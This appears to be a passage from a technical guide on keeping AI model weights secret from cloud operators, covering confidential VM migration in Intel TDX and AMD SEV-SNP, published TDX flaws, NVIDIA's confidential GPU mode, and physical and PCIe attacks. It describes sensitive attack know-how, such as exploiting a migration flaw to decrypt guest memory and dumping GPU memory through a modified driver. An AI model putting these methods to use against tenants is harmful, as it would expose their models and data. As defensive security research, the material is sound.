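| Operator function | Bare metal | AWS Nitro | Confidential VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory from host software | No host software | Staff have no command for it | Gives no plaintext |
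| Ordinary live migration | Not available | Depends on AWS's software | Doesn't work without support from the processor |
| Suspension and memory snapshots | Not available | Depends on AWS's software | Ordinary methods save no readable private memory |
| Dump of one guest by the host | Not available | Staff have no command for it | No readable private memory |
| Host kernel dump | No host kernel | Hypervisor doesn't map guest memory | No readable private memory |
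| Memory introspection | Only through firmware or attached hardware | Staff have no command for it | Fails at the registers or page tables |
| DMA by the operator's devices | Limited by the tenant's IOMMU settings | Controlled by AWS | Gives no plaintext of private memory |
| Management controller and firmware | May be able to reach weights | Controlled by AWS | Not trusted, and kept from private memory |
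| Copying data sent to emulated disks and networks | Possible unless the tenant encrypts it | Possible unless the tenant encrypts it | Possible unless the tenant encrypts it |
| Reading a dump on the tenant's disk | Possible unless the tenant encrypts it | Possible unless the tenant encrypts it | Possible unless the tenant encrypts it |
| Stopping the machine | Possible | Possible | Possible |

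## Moving or saving a confidential VM

A hypervisor can't live-migrate a confidential VM the way it does an ordinary one, because it can't read the VM's private memory. Copying the ciphertext wouldn't help either. In their talk *Compromising confidential compute and then fixing it*, Microsoft security researchers Hania and Netzer explain that a guest's encryption works only with one particular installation of TDX, so another server couldn't decrypt the pages.

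The hypervisors can still transfer the data, but a component the tenant trusts has to check whether the destination is safe. Otherwise the operator could send the VM to a server with outdated firmware, or to a program that only imitates the right hardware. The trusted component also has to get a decryption key to the destination without exposing it to either host.

Only one copy of the guest should run after the move. If a guest locks an account after ten wrong passwords, an operator who could run a hundred copies of it would get a thousand guesses. Copies that start from the same memory may also generate the same random numbers, which can break some kinds of encryption.

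*Secure Live Migration of Encrypted VMs* (Carvalho and Sailer, 2025) proposes putting a trusted migration agent in the guest's firmware on platforms such as AMD's SEV. Intel puts its migration agent in a separate confidential VM, called a Migration TD.

### How Intel TDX moves a guest

Swidowski and colleagues describe TDX migration in detail, as do Hania, Villard and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*. It works like this:

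1. Before the guest first runs, the source host binds a migration agent to it. The TDX module calculates a hash of the agent's identity and includes it in the guest's attestation report. The report also has a "migratable" bit, which shows whether the guest may move at all.
2. When the operator wants to move the guest, the destination host creates an empty guest and binds its own agent to that.
3. The two agents attest to each other, so each knows what hardware and software the other is running on.
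4. The agents check both platforms against a migration policy. The policy covers the guest's attributes, the lowest acceptable security versions and the version of the migration protocol.
5. The TDX module on each host generates a 256-bit session key. The agents exchange these keys and write them into metadata that neither host can read.
6. The source module encrypts the guest's private memory with a session key and hands it to the host in pieces called migration bundles, which the host sends across the network. The guest keeps running, and the module exports changed pages again.
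7. The module pauses the guest and exports its registers, its other changing state and the pages that are still out of date.
8. The destination module decrypts the bundles and checks that each page has the same address and attributes as at the source. It stores the pages under the new guest's own memory key.
9. The source module issues a "start token". The source guest can no longer run, and the destination guest can start once its module has accepted the token and completed the switch.

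The key that protects the guest's memory on the source server never has to leave the processor. An administrator on either host, or anyone who records the migration traffic, sees only ciphertext. If the guest holds 140 GB of model weights in private memory, the weights pass through both hypervisors, but neither can read them.

A dishonest host could try to discard some of the bundles. According to leinux's *tdx live migration* (2025), an engineer's notes on the feature, the start token contains the total number of bundles exported since the migration began. Suppose the source exports a page in bundle 40, the guest changes the page, and the source exports it again in bundle 90. If the host drops bundle 90, the destination has the old version of the page, but it has also received one bundle fewer than the total in the token, so the module doesn't let the guest start.

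The destination guest can start before all its memory has arrived. The source has stopped by then, so each remaining page has only one version and the pages can arrive in any order. If the guest needs a missing page, its host can request that page next. Starting early shortens the pause for a guest that changes its memory quickly, such as a training job.

This protection doesn't cover everything the guest uses. The hosts copy shared buffers in the ordinary way, so any plaintext the guest has left there is as exposed as it was before the move. The bundles contain host memory and processor state, but not the memory of a separate GPU. The guest takes no part in its migration and isn't told about it, so a tenant who wants to know when its guest moves needs a notice from the operator.

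### Intel's alternative to the agent

Intel (2025) has published a draft design that replaces the Migration TD with an extension of the TDX module. The operator supplies a migration policy when it creates the guest, and nobody can change the policy during the guest's lifetime. The module stores a hash of the policy, and the attestation report includes that hash. Before each move, the module checks that the policy the host presents matches the hash.

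The draft would make the tenant's job easier. With a Migration TD, the tenant has to know which agent a hash stands for and how that agent applies its policy. Under the draft, the tenant could instead write the policy, calculate its hash and look for that value in the report. But every tenant with a migratable guest would then have to trust Intel's extension. Intel describes the draft as unfinished and doesn't commit to releasing it as a product.

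### AMD's arrangement

AMD has changed its approach between versions. According to *VM Migration*, documentation from the confidential computing software vendor enclaive, the owner of an SEV or SEV-ES guest supplied a policy that set whether the guest could move and to what kinds of system. The AMD chip's security processor enforced the policy by authenticating the security processor at the destination.

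With SEV-SNP, AMD has a migration agent enforce the policy, much as Intel did. The agent can enforce more detailed rules than a fixed chip could, but the tenant must trust one more program. A guest's settings determine whether it may have a migration agent. The attestation report shows this setting and identifies the agent, so a tenant can check both before releasing a key.

### Whether an export can serve as a snapshot

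A migration gives the host an encrypted copy of the guest's private memory, and the host could write that copy to disk instead of sending it. Intel's migration specification covers "cold" migration, in which the host suspends the guest, transfers it and resumes it. According to enclaive, an AMD migration agent may store the exported state for later use.

The exported file is useless without the session key. In TDX, the module on each host generates a new session key for each move, and the agents attach the keys to one empty guest. An operator that deletes that guest shouldn't be able to import the old bundles into another one. A stored TDX export would therefore work as a snapshot only if an agent had kept the keys. A thief who got both the file and the keys could read the weights even years later.

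Replay is harder to prevent. The start token shows that a copy is complete, but not that it's the latest. This doesn't matter in a live migration, because the source can't run again once the destination has taken over. But suppose an agent saves a guest, restores it on Monday, and receives a request to restore the same file on Friday. The TDX module on Friday's server has no record of Monday's restore. The agent therefore needs a record that the copy is out of date, kept where the operator can't roll it back. It could use a counter on a server the tenant controls, or ask the tenant's key server for permission before each restore.

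Restoring an old copy can bring back software with a flaw the tenant has since fixed, or a password the tenant has since revoked, though it doesn't reveal weights by itself. The restored guest also resumes after the tenant has checked its attestation report and sent the key, so the tenant may get no chance to withhold the key.

A tenant running a model server has little reason to accept these risks, because it can shut the server down, start a new guest and load the weights from an encrypted file. The new guest has to pass attestation before it gets the decryption key. A training job can restart the same way from a checkpoint that the guest encrypted before writing it to disk.

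### Google's 2026 review

Swidowski and colleagues examined TDX 1.5 in mid-2025, in cooperation with Intel. Of the 34,862 lines added since version 1.0, 8,034 define guest metadata, processor settings and the state tables that migration needs. Unlike Google's earlier reviewers, the researchers had a working TDX server to test on. They also used language models to navigate the specifications and analyse the code.

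The most serious of the five vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-30513, allowed a host to turn on the debug attribute of a migrating guest. It came from a missing check between two ways of creating a guest.

A host can build a new guest from settings it supplies or import a guest from elsewhere. A new guest can have debugging on only if it isn't migratable. An imported guest must be migratable and have debugging off. The TDX module enforced each of these rules correctly.

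However, the module didn't record that an import had begun. An import can take a while, so the module may pause partway to let the host do other work. During a pause, the module still classed the guest as not yet created, so it would accept a command to build it. That command could overwrite the imported settings even if it failed, and the module didn't check them again when the import resumed.

With debugging on, the host could read the key for the incoming bundles and use it to decrypt all the guest's private memory, including any weights. The host didn't have to complete the move, so it could keep exporting pages from the original guest indefinitely to monitor its memory. A new attestation report from the original guest would probably have looked normal, because that guest's settings hadn't changed.

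Intel fixed the flaw by adding a state that marks an import as started. Once a guest is in that state, the module rejects the command to build a new guest. Intel (2026) rates the flaw as high severity, scoring it 7.9 out of 10 on the older of two scales and 8.4 on the newer.

| Processor | Affected TDX module versions | Fixed from |
|---|---|---|
| 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable | 1.5.20 and earlier | 1.5.24 or 1.5.25 |
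| Xeon 6 with E-cores | 1.5.20 and earlier | 1.5.24 or 1.5.25 |
| Xeon 6 with P-cores, and Xeon 6 SoC | 2.0.12 and earlier | 2.0.14 |

Intel sent the fixes to its customers between September and December 2025, before it disclosed the flaws on 10 February 2026. It planned to change its attestation service after the disclosure so that tenants could check whether a server had the update without relying on the operator.

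Three of the other four vulnerabilities relied on speculative execution. The fourth was an error in how the module read imported settings, which could reveal up to 8 KB of the module's own working memory. None of the four gave the host a guest's weights directly, though an attacker might use what they leaked to prepare another attack.

Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities against its confidential VM customers. This is only mildly reassuring for CVE-2025-30513, because exploiting it requires a migratable guest and Google Cloud doesn't offer migration for TDX. The finding also covers only one operator.

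The researchers tested the mechanism that moves a guest, but they didn't review Intel's migration agent, the program that decides where the guest may go, because it wasn't considered ready. Intel publishes an open-source sample agent that others can inspect, but an operator may run a different version.

### The earlier Microsoft review

Hania and colleagues had already examined TDX 1.5 for Microsoft and Intel. Over four months they investigated 29 possible routes of attack, confirmed six vulnerabilities and made 15 further recommendations. They published the results in August 2024. For this work, Microsoft built an emulator that runs the TDX module without TDX hardware, and later released it as open source.

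Four of the six vulnerabilities were in live migration. The first came from circular trust. A tenant trusts a migration agent because the guest's attestation report identifies it, but during a move, only the agent protected the data the module uses to produce that report. A hostile host with its own agent could alter this data in transit and end up with a malicious guest whose report matched a genuine guest's. A tenant who relied on the report would then send the malicious guest the decryption key for the weights.

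Tenants who forbade migration were also exposed. The module didn't check that an imported guest was migratable, so the forged report could falsely indicate that the guest had never been able to move. Intel added that check and made every report identify the agent that the destination host bound before the move, so a hostile agent can no longer be hidden.

Another flaw let a host replace the agent of a running guest. Intel had included a feature for reconnecting an agent whose hash had changed, but the feature recognized the agent only by an identifier. A host could forge the identifier, attach its own agent and decrypt the guest during a move. Because of a related error, the guest's report still showed the old agent's hash. Intel removed the feature. In the fourth migration flaw, missing checks on imported data could make the module read or write the wrong memory.

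The two remaining vulnerabilities were unrelated to migration. One involved a processor feature that logs the instructions a program runs. A host could use it to overwrite the TDX module's memory and take control of the module, which would expose every confidential VM on the server. The other let an ordinary program crash the virtual machine it was running in. Intel fixed both.

The two reviews found eleven vulnerabilities. Seven of them, four from Microsoft's review and three from Google's, were in code for moving guests or binding migration agents. Hania and Netzer said that bugs in TDX were hard to find and that the review had greatly increased their confidence in confidential computing. Microsoft sells confidential VMs, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its researchers did get several serious flaws fixed. Google's team still found another serious flaw in the same feature about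 two years later, so tenants should expect more.

### What the clouds offer

According to its July 2026 documentation, Google Cloud supports live migration only for confidential VMs that use AMD SEV, run on N2D or C3D machines and were created after 15 January 2024. Another copy of the same page lists only N2D machines with AMD's Milan processors, so a tenant with a C3D machine should confirm that it is supported. Google made the feature generally available in February 2024, according to Google Cloud's release notes.

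All of Google's other confidential VMs stop for host maintenance and restart afterwards. TDX guests on C3 machines get seven days' notice, SEV-SNP guests on N2D machines get one hour, and SEV guests on C2D machines get none. Emergency maintenance can come with less notice or none. A tenant that rents a whole server can choose a four-hour window in which Google may carry out maintenance.

Google therefore doesn't migrate SEV-SNP or TDX VMs, the confidential VMs that are suitable for weights. The tenant has to plan for restarts, and its key server must be available to check a new attestation report after each one.

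In April 2026, Microsoft's *About Azure confidential VMs* still listed live migration as unsupported. Microsoft then announced Confidential Live Migration for TDX guests at its 2026 Build conference. Schwiger (2026) reports in *Intel Israel and Microsoft Remove a Key Limitation in Secured Cloud* that about 20 Intel engineers developed the feature, and that Microsoft is rolling it out to the DCesv6, ECesv6, DCedsv6 and ECedsv6 series.

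It's less clear which customers can use Azure's live migration for confidential VMs. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) describes an Azure talk on 23 June that would "look ahead" to live migration and include a demonstration, which suggests that Microsoft hadn't yet released it to everyone. According to Petri's *Confidential Live Migration Enables Secure Azure VM Transfers without Reboots*, Azure checks the guest and its current host, then the target host, and only then exchanges keys and transfers memory. The switch to the new host is one-way. This description fits Intel's general design, but a tenant can't tell from it what the policy requires of the target host or who can change the policy.

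Azure's confidential VMs with H100 GPUs use AMD SEV-SNP, according to Microsoft, so TDX live migration doesn't apply to them. It could still affect a job's supporting machines, such as one that converts weights or stores their key. Older documentation may be out of date in implying that guests on the four TDX series stay on one host, and the migratable bit in the attestation report is better evidence.

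### When to allow migration

A tenant should forbid migration for any machine that holds plaintext weights or their decryption key, unless stopping the machine would do serious harm. The operator can run the model without migration, and allowing it adds another program the tenant must trust and a large amount of code in which reviewers keep finding flaws.

Forbidding migration usually disrupts inference very little. If a model server stops twice a month for maintenance and takes five minutes to return each time, it's unavailable for ten minutes out of about 43,200, or 0.02% of the month. A tenant with two servers and enough notice can avoid almost all of that downtime by sending requests to the other server. Training jobs already need checkpoints in case hardware fails, and they can resume from these after maintenance. The case for migration is stronger if a machine has no replica and can't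 save its state quickly, or if the operator stops machines without notice.

As with debugging, asking the operator to turn migration off isn't enough. The tenant's key server should check the attestation report and withhold the key if the settings are wrong:

| Item to check | If migration is forbidden | If migration is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| TDX migratable bit | Off | On |
| Agent hash in a TDX report | Zero | Matches an agent the tenant has examined |
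| SEV-SNP setting for migration agents | Not permitted | Permitted, and the report identifies the expected agent |
| Security version | Includes the latest fixes | Includes the latest fixes, and the policy requires the same of every destination |
| Debug attribute | Off | Off, and the policy requires the same at every destination |

The security version matters even where migration is forbidden, because the forged reports in the Microsoft review could imitate a guest that never moves.

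If the tenant allows migration, it also needs to read the migration policy. Swidowski and colleagues warn that a badly configured policy could let a guest move to a host with known vulnerabilities, so a tenant that checked a patched server could end up on an unpatched one. The tenant should ask who writes the policy and whether the operator can loosen it after the guest has started. It should also ask for notice of each move, so that it can request a new attestation report from the destination before sending the guest more secrets.

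## Protecting weights in GPU memory and on the way there

A confidential VM hides weights from the host only while they are in its private memory. To use a GPU, the VM has to send them over PCIe, the link between the GPU and the rest of the server, to memory that the CPU's encryption doesn't cover. Confidential GPU mode, which NVIDIA introduced with its Hopper GPUs, protects the link and the GPU's memory.

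### Reading an ordinary GPU's memory

A GPU makes its control registers and memory available to the CPU as ranges of PCIe addresses, called BARs after the base address registers that define them. When the CPU reads an address in one of these ranges, the GPU returns the data stored there. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) that when the GPU's confidential mode is off, a host administrator can freely read and change both the registers and the memory, even if the GPU is assigned to a confidential VM. A confidential VM with an ordinary GPU therefore protects a tenant's weights only until they leave the CPU.

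Software that controls the GPU's driver can copy the memory much faster by using the GPU's copy engines, which move large blocks of data to and from host memory by DMA. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, modified NVIDIA's driver to use these engines and saved a GPU's entire memory to a file. A tenant who rents a VM with its own GPU runs the driver, but if the tenant rents a container or a virtual GPU, the operator runs driver software on the host and could make the same change.

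An operator could use either the PCIe addresses or the driver to get the GPU image that AiP needs to rebuild a model.

The saved file also contained the GPU's page tables, which the researchers wanted to study. This is a problem for CloakLM, the defence that scatters a model's pages across GPU memory. Jain and colleagues assume that the thief can't see which physical page belongs where, but a complete copy of the memory would include the tables that record this.

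*TunneLs for Bootlegging* presents a covert channel between tenants who share a GPU through MIG, NVIDIA's feature for dividing a GPU into hardware partitions. The partitions share a cache of address translations, and a program in one partition can signal to another by competing for space in it. Zhang and colleagues used their modified driver as a research tool. CloakLM's paper incorrectly cites their work for a different attack, in which a host that takes no part in the job reads GPU memory while the PCIe link is idle.

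The channel carried up to 31 kilobits per second on a commercial cloud, which makes it much better suited to stealing an encryption key than a model. At that speed, the 140 GB model from the earlier examples would take about 418 days to send, and the thief would first need a program running on the tenant's side.

### The Hermes attack on PCIe traffic

A thief can also get the weights from the link between the host and the GPU. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recorded PCIe traffic with a device placed on that link, and rebuilt whole models from the recording. They were thinking of companies that sell a model to run on the customer's own hardware, where the customer might copy it to avoid the yearly licence fee. They assumed that the CPU and GPU were each well protected, leaving the link as the weak point.

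Only 1% to 2% of the recorded packets were useful, and many arrived out of order. The researchers had studied the traffic of known models, so they could recognize each type of layer by the code that the CPU sent to the GPU. They then recorded the traffic of an unknown model while it processed one image. Rebuilding the model took 5 to 17 minutes.

The experiment covered three image-recognition models on three consumer GPUs. Each copy rebuilt from the recorded PCIe traffic had the same weights as the original and scored the same on 10,000 test images, which showed that this traffic can contain everything needed to rebuild a model. The models were tiny compared with a modern language model. Recording the link required physical access to the server, which an operator has.

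A model server normally sends its weights to the GPU once, when it loads the model, so a recording that started later would miss most of them. A job that keeps some layers in host memory sends those layers repeatedly. Encrypting the traffic with keys that the host doesn't have protects the weights in both cases.

### How confidential GPU mode works

NVIDIA hasn't published a full specification of the mode, and much of its software is closed. Gu and colleagues worked out the design from NVIDIA's patents, talks and open-source drivers, and by recording what the drivers exchanged with an H100. Their account is the most detailed here, but the parts that describe the inside of the GPU are partly inferred.

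Several small processors on the GPU manage the mode. One starts first and checks the firmware. Another, the GPU System Processor (GSP), carries out management commands from the driver. A third, called SEC2, handles security tasks such as erasing memory. The mode works like this:

1. The operator turns the mode on. The GPU stores the setting and applies it at the next reset.
2. The GPU starts its processors one after another, and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before running it. The driver supplies some of this firmware, but an altered copy fails the check.
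3. The driver in the confidential VM and the GSP agree on a shared secret. Both sides use it to calculate the session keys that protect their traffic.
4. The GPU closes most of its memory to the host. NVIDIA calls this area the compute protected region. A firewall also hides most of the control registers.
5. Software in the VM checks a signed attestation report on the GPU's firmware and configuration. If the report is acceptable, the tenant can set the GPU to "ready".
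6. The driver encrypts data in the VM's private memory and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, which is shared memory that the host can read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext by DMA, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return the same way, encrypted by the GPU and decrypted in the VM.
7. When the driver frees GPU memory, SEC2 overwrites it with zeros. According to NVIDIA's patents, a reset deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can see it again.

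An H100 uses 44 session keys. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 belong to the eight copy engines that carry bulk data. Each copy engine has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the operating system's kernel.

The reset rules matter because the operator can turn the mode on or off. Turning it off during a job has no effect until the next reset, which should erase the weights, so the tenant loses the job but the operator does not get the model. The next tenant should also get an empty GPU, even if the previous tenant left a process holding weights in memory.

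The GPU also blocks a program from accessing memory outside the protected region once the program has used that region. A faulty program therefore can't write weights directly to memory that the host can read.

### Sending the 140 GB model

Suppose the loader has decrypted the 140 GB model in private memory and sends it to a B200. Asad and Grunseid measured the mode's speed on Blackwell GPUs and found that the driver handled transfers in pieces of about 517 KB, so the model would cross in roughly 270,000 pieces.

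The sender encrypts each piece with the session key and a counter, which the sender and the GPU both increase after every piece. If the host replaces piece 500 with a copy of piece 499, the authentication check fails because the GPU uses the counter for piece 500, and the GPU rejects the data. The host can count the pieces and estimate the model's size, but it can't read or replace the weights.

The driver encrypts data only as it moves from private memory to the GPU, so the tenant still has to keep the model file encrypted until it reaches private memory.

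### What the IBM and Ohio State tests found

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's main range of control registers from the host, 4 bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned values, while with it on, 99.78% returned zero and 1,042 locations returned something other than zero or an error code. NVIDIA doesn't document what those locations do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether exposing them was safe and asked NVIDIA to explain why the host needs them.

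They then looked at six kinds of traffic between the VM and the GPU:

| Data path | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|
| Management commands to the GSP | The commands are encrypted, but their queue headers are not. The host can follow the activity and might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The data is encrypted, but timing distinguishes transfers of 4,096 bytes from those of 256 bytes or less |
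| Reports of GPU memory faults | The reports are encrypted, but the host can see when a new one arrives |
| Unified memory, which moves pages between CPU and GPU automatically | The data is encrypted. The queue that sets up the secure channels is exposed, though SEC2 checks the signatures on its commands |
| Erasing freed memory | The host can read the signed erase commands and might falsify the signal that they have finished |
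| CUDA programs, including the copying of weights | Unknown, because NVIDIA's software for this path is closed |

None of these findings exposed weights to the host. The exposed headers and timing reveal something about what the job is doing, and changing the queues might disrupt the job. A false "finished" signal could lead the driver to reuse memory that still contains old data. That data would still be behind the firewall, so another of the tenant's own programs would be more likely to see it than the host.

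The CUDA path matters most to a tenant protecting a model, because the weights travel along it. The researchers saw NVIDIA's CUDA driver request keys for the copy engines and SEC2, which fits the expected design, but they couldn't follow the data further.

Asad and Grunseid provide some of the missing evidence. They counted calls to the decryption software while a B200 sent 8.25 GiB of data to the VM, and the calls processed 8.44 GiB. This suggests that the GPU encrypted essentially everything it sent. But weights mostly travel in the other direction, and the test was part of a performance study, not a security audit. A tenant could check that direction by counting encryption calls in its own VM while loading a model. The calls should process at least as many bytes as the weights contain.

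The IBM and Ohio State experiments all used a single H100 per VM and two driver versions. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA, so newer drivers may behave differently. Drivers that appeared during the work had already improved on earlier ones by using separate keys for erasing memory instead of a key shared with other tasks.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

The protection depends on the GPU's generation and how many GPUs the VM uses. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the hardware for running containers inside confidential VMs. The table combines that list with findings from Gu and colleagues and from Asad and Grunseid.

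| | One H100 or H200 | Several H100s or H200s | One or several B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required setting | Confidential mode | Protected PCIe mode | Confidential mode |
| PCIe traffic | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink traffic between GPUs | None | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Plaintext, closed to the host | Plaintext, closed to the host | Closed to the host, but sources disagree on encryption |
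| Direct GPU access to the VM's private memory | No | No | Not yet |

NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. On Hopper, a VM with several GPUs needs a separate setting called Protected PCIe, which leaves NVLink unencrypted. Gu and colleagues, citing a 2025 NVIDIA talk, say the company did this for performance. Jain and colleagues describe NVLink traffic as encrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell, but the NVIDIA talk is better evidence for Hopper.

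The 140 GB model doesn't fit on one 80 GB H100, so a tenant using H100s needs Protected PCIe, which leaves data sent between the GPUs over NVLink in plaintext. A single B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory, so it can hold the whole model without any NVLink traffic.

When several GPUs run a model for inference, they usually exchange intermediate results over NVLink, while each GPU's weights stay in place. In a training job that divides the weights evenly, the GPUs also exchange weights, so the entire model may cross NVLink in every pass. An attacker would need access to the NVLink connections or switches to intercept the weights, but plaintext NVLink is still a much greater risk for training than for inference. Some fast-loading methods also copy weights from one GPU to another, and a tenant on Hopper should avoid them.

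For confidential containers, NVIDIA requires all the GPUs on a host to be in confidential mode and assigned to one VM. Other tenants therefore can't use the server's GPUs or launch attacks such as *GPUBreach*, which need a hostile program on the same GPU. But a tenant may have to rent the whole server.

Both generations use staging buffers because the GPU can't access the VM's private memory. Intel and AMD have designed more direct methods, TDX Connect and SEV-TIO. After the VM has checked the GPU, the GPU can read and write private memory itself, and hardware encrypts the PCIe link. Command queues could then move into private memory, which should close several of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found. However, the VM must trust the GPU with direct access to its memory.

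NVIDIA planned to support this on Blackwell, but Gu and colleagues report that the release notes for NVIDIA's version 590 driver still listed only staging buffers for both generations. Linux added initial support for PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, in February 2026. A tenant offered "trusted I/O" should ask whether the server's driver, kernel and CPU all support it.

NVIDIA's list doesn't include Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Before putting weights on a Rubin GPU, a tenant should get documentation showing whether the GPU encrypts NVLink and GPU memory, and how many GPUs one confidential VM can use.

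### Whether Blackwell encrypts its memory

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that H100 memory is unencrypted and that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, adds memory encryption. They tested only an H100 and give no source for the claim about the B100. Jain and colleagues write that GPU memory is plaintext behind access control on both Hopper and Blackwell. They rely on the study by Gu and colleagues, which also tested only H100s.

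Jain and colleagues argue that encrypting every memory access would make a GPU far too slow. CPUs already encrypt the memory of confidential VMs with a modest slowdown, so this argument isn't strong by itself. The slowdown could be larger on a GPU, however, because GPU memory is much faster.

Asad and Grunseid's paper doesn't settle whether the B200 encrypts weights in GPU memory. Its introduction describes them as encrypted there, but its detailed list of what the B200 encrypts includes only PCIe copies, commands and NVLink traffic. They found that calculation on the GPU was almost as fast in confidential mode as outside it. That could mean that the memory is unencrypted, or that the encryption hardware is fast enough to keep up.

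The question is therefore open, and a tenant should assume that weights in Blackwell memory are plaintext. The firewall still blocks the host from reading them. Encryption would mainly help against someone who reads the memory chips directly. It might not help if a flaw let the host past the firewall, because the GPU could decrypt the data before returning it. Gu and colleagues exclude physical probing from the mode's threat model, and note that opening the package to reach its memory would be difficult and could destroy the chip.

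A tenant with a small model and very strict requirements can avoid GPU memory altogether. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models in TDX VMs on Intel CPUs, where the processor encrypts all private memory, and they recommend this for small models with light use. Their largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was slower than their target of 200 milliseconds per word.

### Checkpoints and migration

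Confidential GPU mode also disables some functions that copy GPU memory. In an undated thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, a developer reported that `cuda-checkpoint` failed in this mode with the message "operation not supported". According to the reply, the mode supported neither checkpointing nor live migration, because a malicious operator could migrate a tenant's data to its own machine. The reply also said that NVIDIA was investigating migration.

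This limitation mostly helps a tenant who wants to keep weights from the operator. Nobody can use `cuda-checkpoint` to move the model out of GPU memory, and the operator can't migrate the GPU's contents to another server. NVIDIA's list also covers only GPUs assigned directly to a VM, so confidential containers aren't supported with the virtual GPUs that a host can suspend to disk.

The tenant cannot use these functions either. A model server must reload its weights after each restart, and products that promise to restore a running GPU program in seconds may not work. Ordinary training checkpoints still work, because the training program copies the weights into private memory through the encrypted path and can encrypt them there before saving.

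Because the thread is undated, a tenant should test `cuda-checkpoint` on the driver version it plans to use. If a later driver supports checkpointing, the tenant needs to know where the saved data goes and who can start a checkpoint. Migration support would raise the same questions about destinations and policies as it does for a confidential VM without a GPU.

### Developer-tools mode

Debugging and profiling tools can reveal what is in GPU memory, so confidential mode restricts them. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, still ran but switched off its tracing of GPU activity. The mode also restricts the GPU's precise timers, because small differences in timing can reveal information about the data.

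Developers can get some of these tools back, including GPU core dumps, by putting the GPU in devtools mode. Asad and Grunseid also had to enable a GPU debug mode, probably the same setting, to measure individual commands. They used those runs to break down how the time was spent, but took their overall speed figures from runs without debug mode, because it adds overhead.

Programs still ran in debug (devtools) mode, so a job that runs normally doesn't prove that its GPU is fully protected. Someone may have enabled this mode for a test and forgotten to turn it off. The operator can also choose the GPU's mode before the VM starts.

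A tenant should treat devtools mode like the debug attribute of a confidential VM. The mode is suitable for test weights or a public model, but a key server should refuse to release the key for real weights to a machine whose GPU is in this mode. Unless NVIDIA documents otherwise for that GPU, the tenant should assume that the mode weakens protection against the host as well as enabling tools inside the VM.

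### AMD GPUs, Google TPUs and AWS Trainium

A confidential VM doesn't protect weights on an accelerator that has no matching protection. If the accelerator can't access the VM's private memory or decrypt what it receives, the VM has to put plaintext weights in a shared buffer, where the host can copy them.

In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues described NVIDIA's confidential computing mode as the only one for accelerators that was coming into large-scale use. Gu and colleagues mention research designs for other AI chips, whose developers often had more freedom to change the hardware. Neither paper shows what AMD, Google or AWS offers today, so a tenant needs the maker's current documentation for the exact chip.

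A company's protections for other parts of its machines may not cover the memory of its AI chips. AMD's SEV-SNP protects a VM's host memory, but that doesn't show that an AMD GPU protects its own. Google Cloud doesn't let tenants suspend machines with TPUs, which removes one way of saving their memory, but the host may still be able to read it. AWS limits what its staff can do on Nitro hosts, but a tenant using Trainium, AWS's own AI chip, should ask whether that commitment covers the chip's memory.

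The accelerator's maker should document that the accelerator blocks the host from accessing its memory and encrypts traffic between itself and a confidential VM. The maker should also document how a tenant can verify both protections through attestation, and when the accelerator erases its memory. If either protection is undocumented, the tenant should assume that the operator can read the weights.

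## Attacks that read confidential memory by physical access or side channels

An operator whose software can't read a confidential VM still has physical access to the server. Its staff can attach equipment to the memory, or infer secrets by observing the VM's behavior from the host. Researchers have done both on current Intel and AMD processors.

### What the vendors exclude

Processor makers promise less protection against physical attacks than against a hostile hypervisor. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a reply to the TEE.fail attack, offers no mitigation because AMD treats physical attacks as out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel says its memory encryption gives "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against someone with physical access. NVIDIA also excludes physical probing from the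 threat model for its confidential GPU mode.

Vendors sometimes supply fixes for attacks outside their threat models, as AMD does in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* with firmware updates against a physical attack on its security processor.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that vendors expect the data centre's operator to provide physical security, but many customers choose confidential VMs so that they don't have to trust the operator. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists insiders, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways an attacker could reach the hardware.

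### Same data, same ciphertext

Server processors encrypt memory with a fast method that uses the VM's key K, the physical address a and the plaintext P:

ciphertext = E(K, a, P)

The key stays the same while the VM runs, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Suppose a program stores a yes-or-no answer at one address, and an observer sees ciphertext X, then Y, then X again. The observer knows that the answer changed and changed back. If the observer learns what X stands for, they can read the answer whenever X appears again, without the key.

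The processor also doesn't check freshness, meaning whether a block of memory holds the latest value written to it. If someone stops a write from reaching memory, the old ciphertext stays there and decrypts normally. TDX's 28-bit check code doesn't detect this, because the old data still has its own valid code. Asad and Grunseid describe hardware that detects replay of old memory contents. Their description is fair for attacks by host software but too strong for attacks using a device on the memory bus, which connects the processor to its memory modules.

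Intel's earlier SGX technology for desktop processors varied the encryption with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave this up on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. With an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block, a server with 1,000 GB of memory would need 125 GB for counters alone, and would have to protect the counters too. Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine in current processors, so a full fix needs new hardware.

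### Four attacks on the memory bus

Each of these attacks uses an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot. Some interposers only record traffic, and others change what the memory does.

| Attack | Processors | Reported equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Vendors' position |
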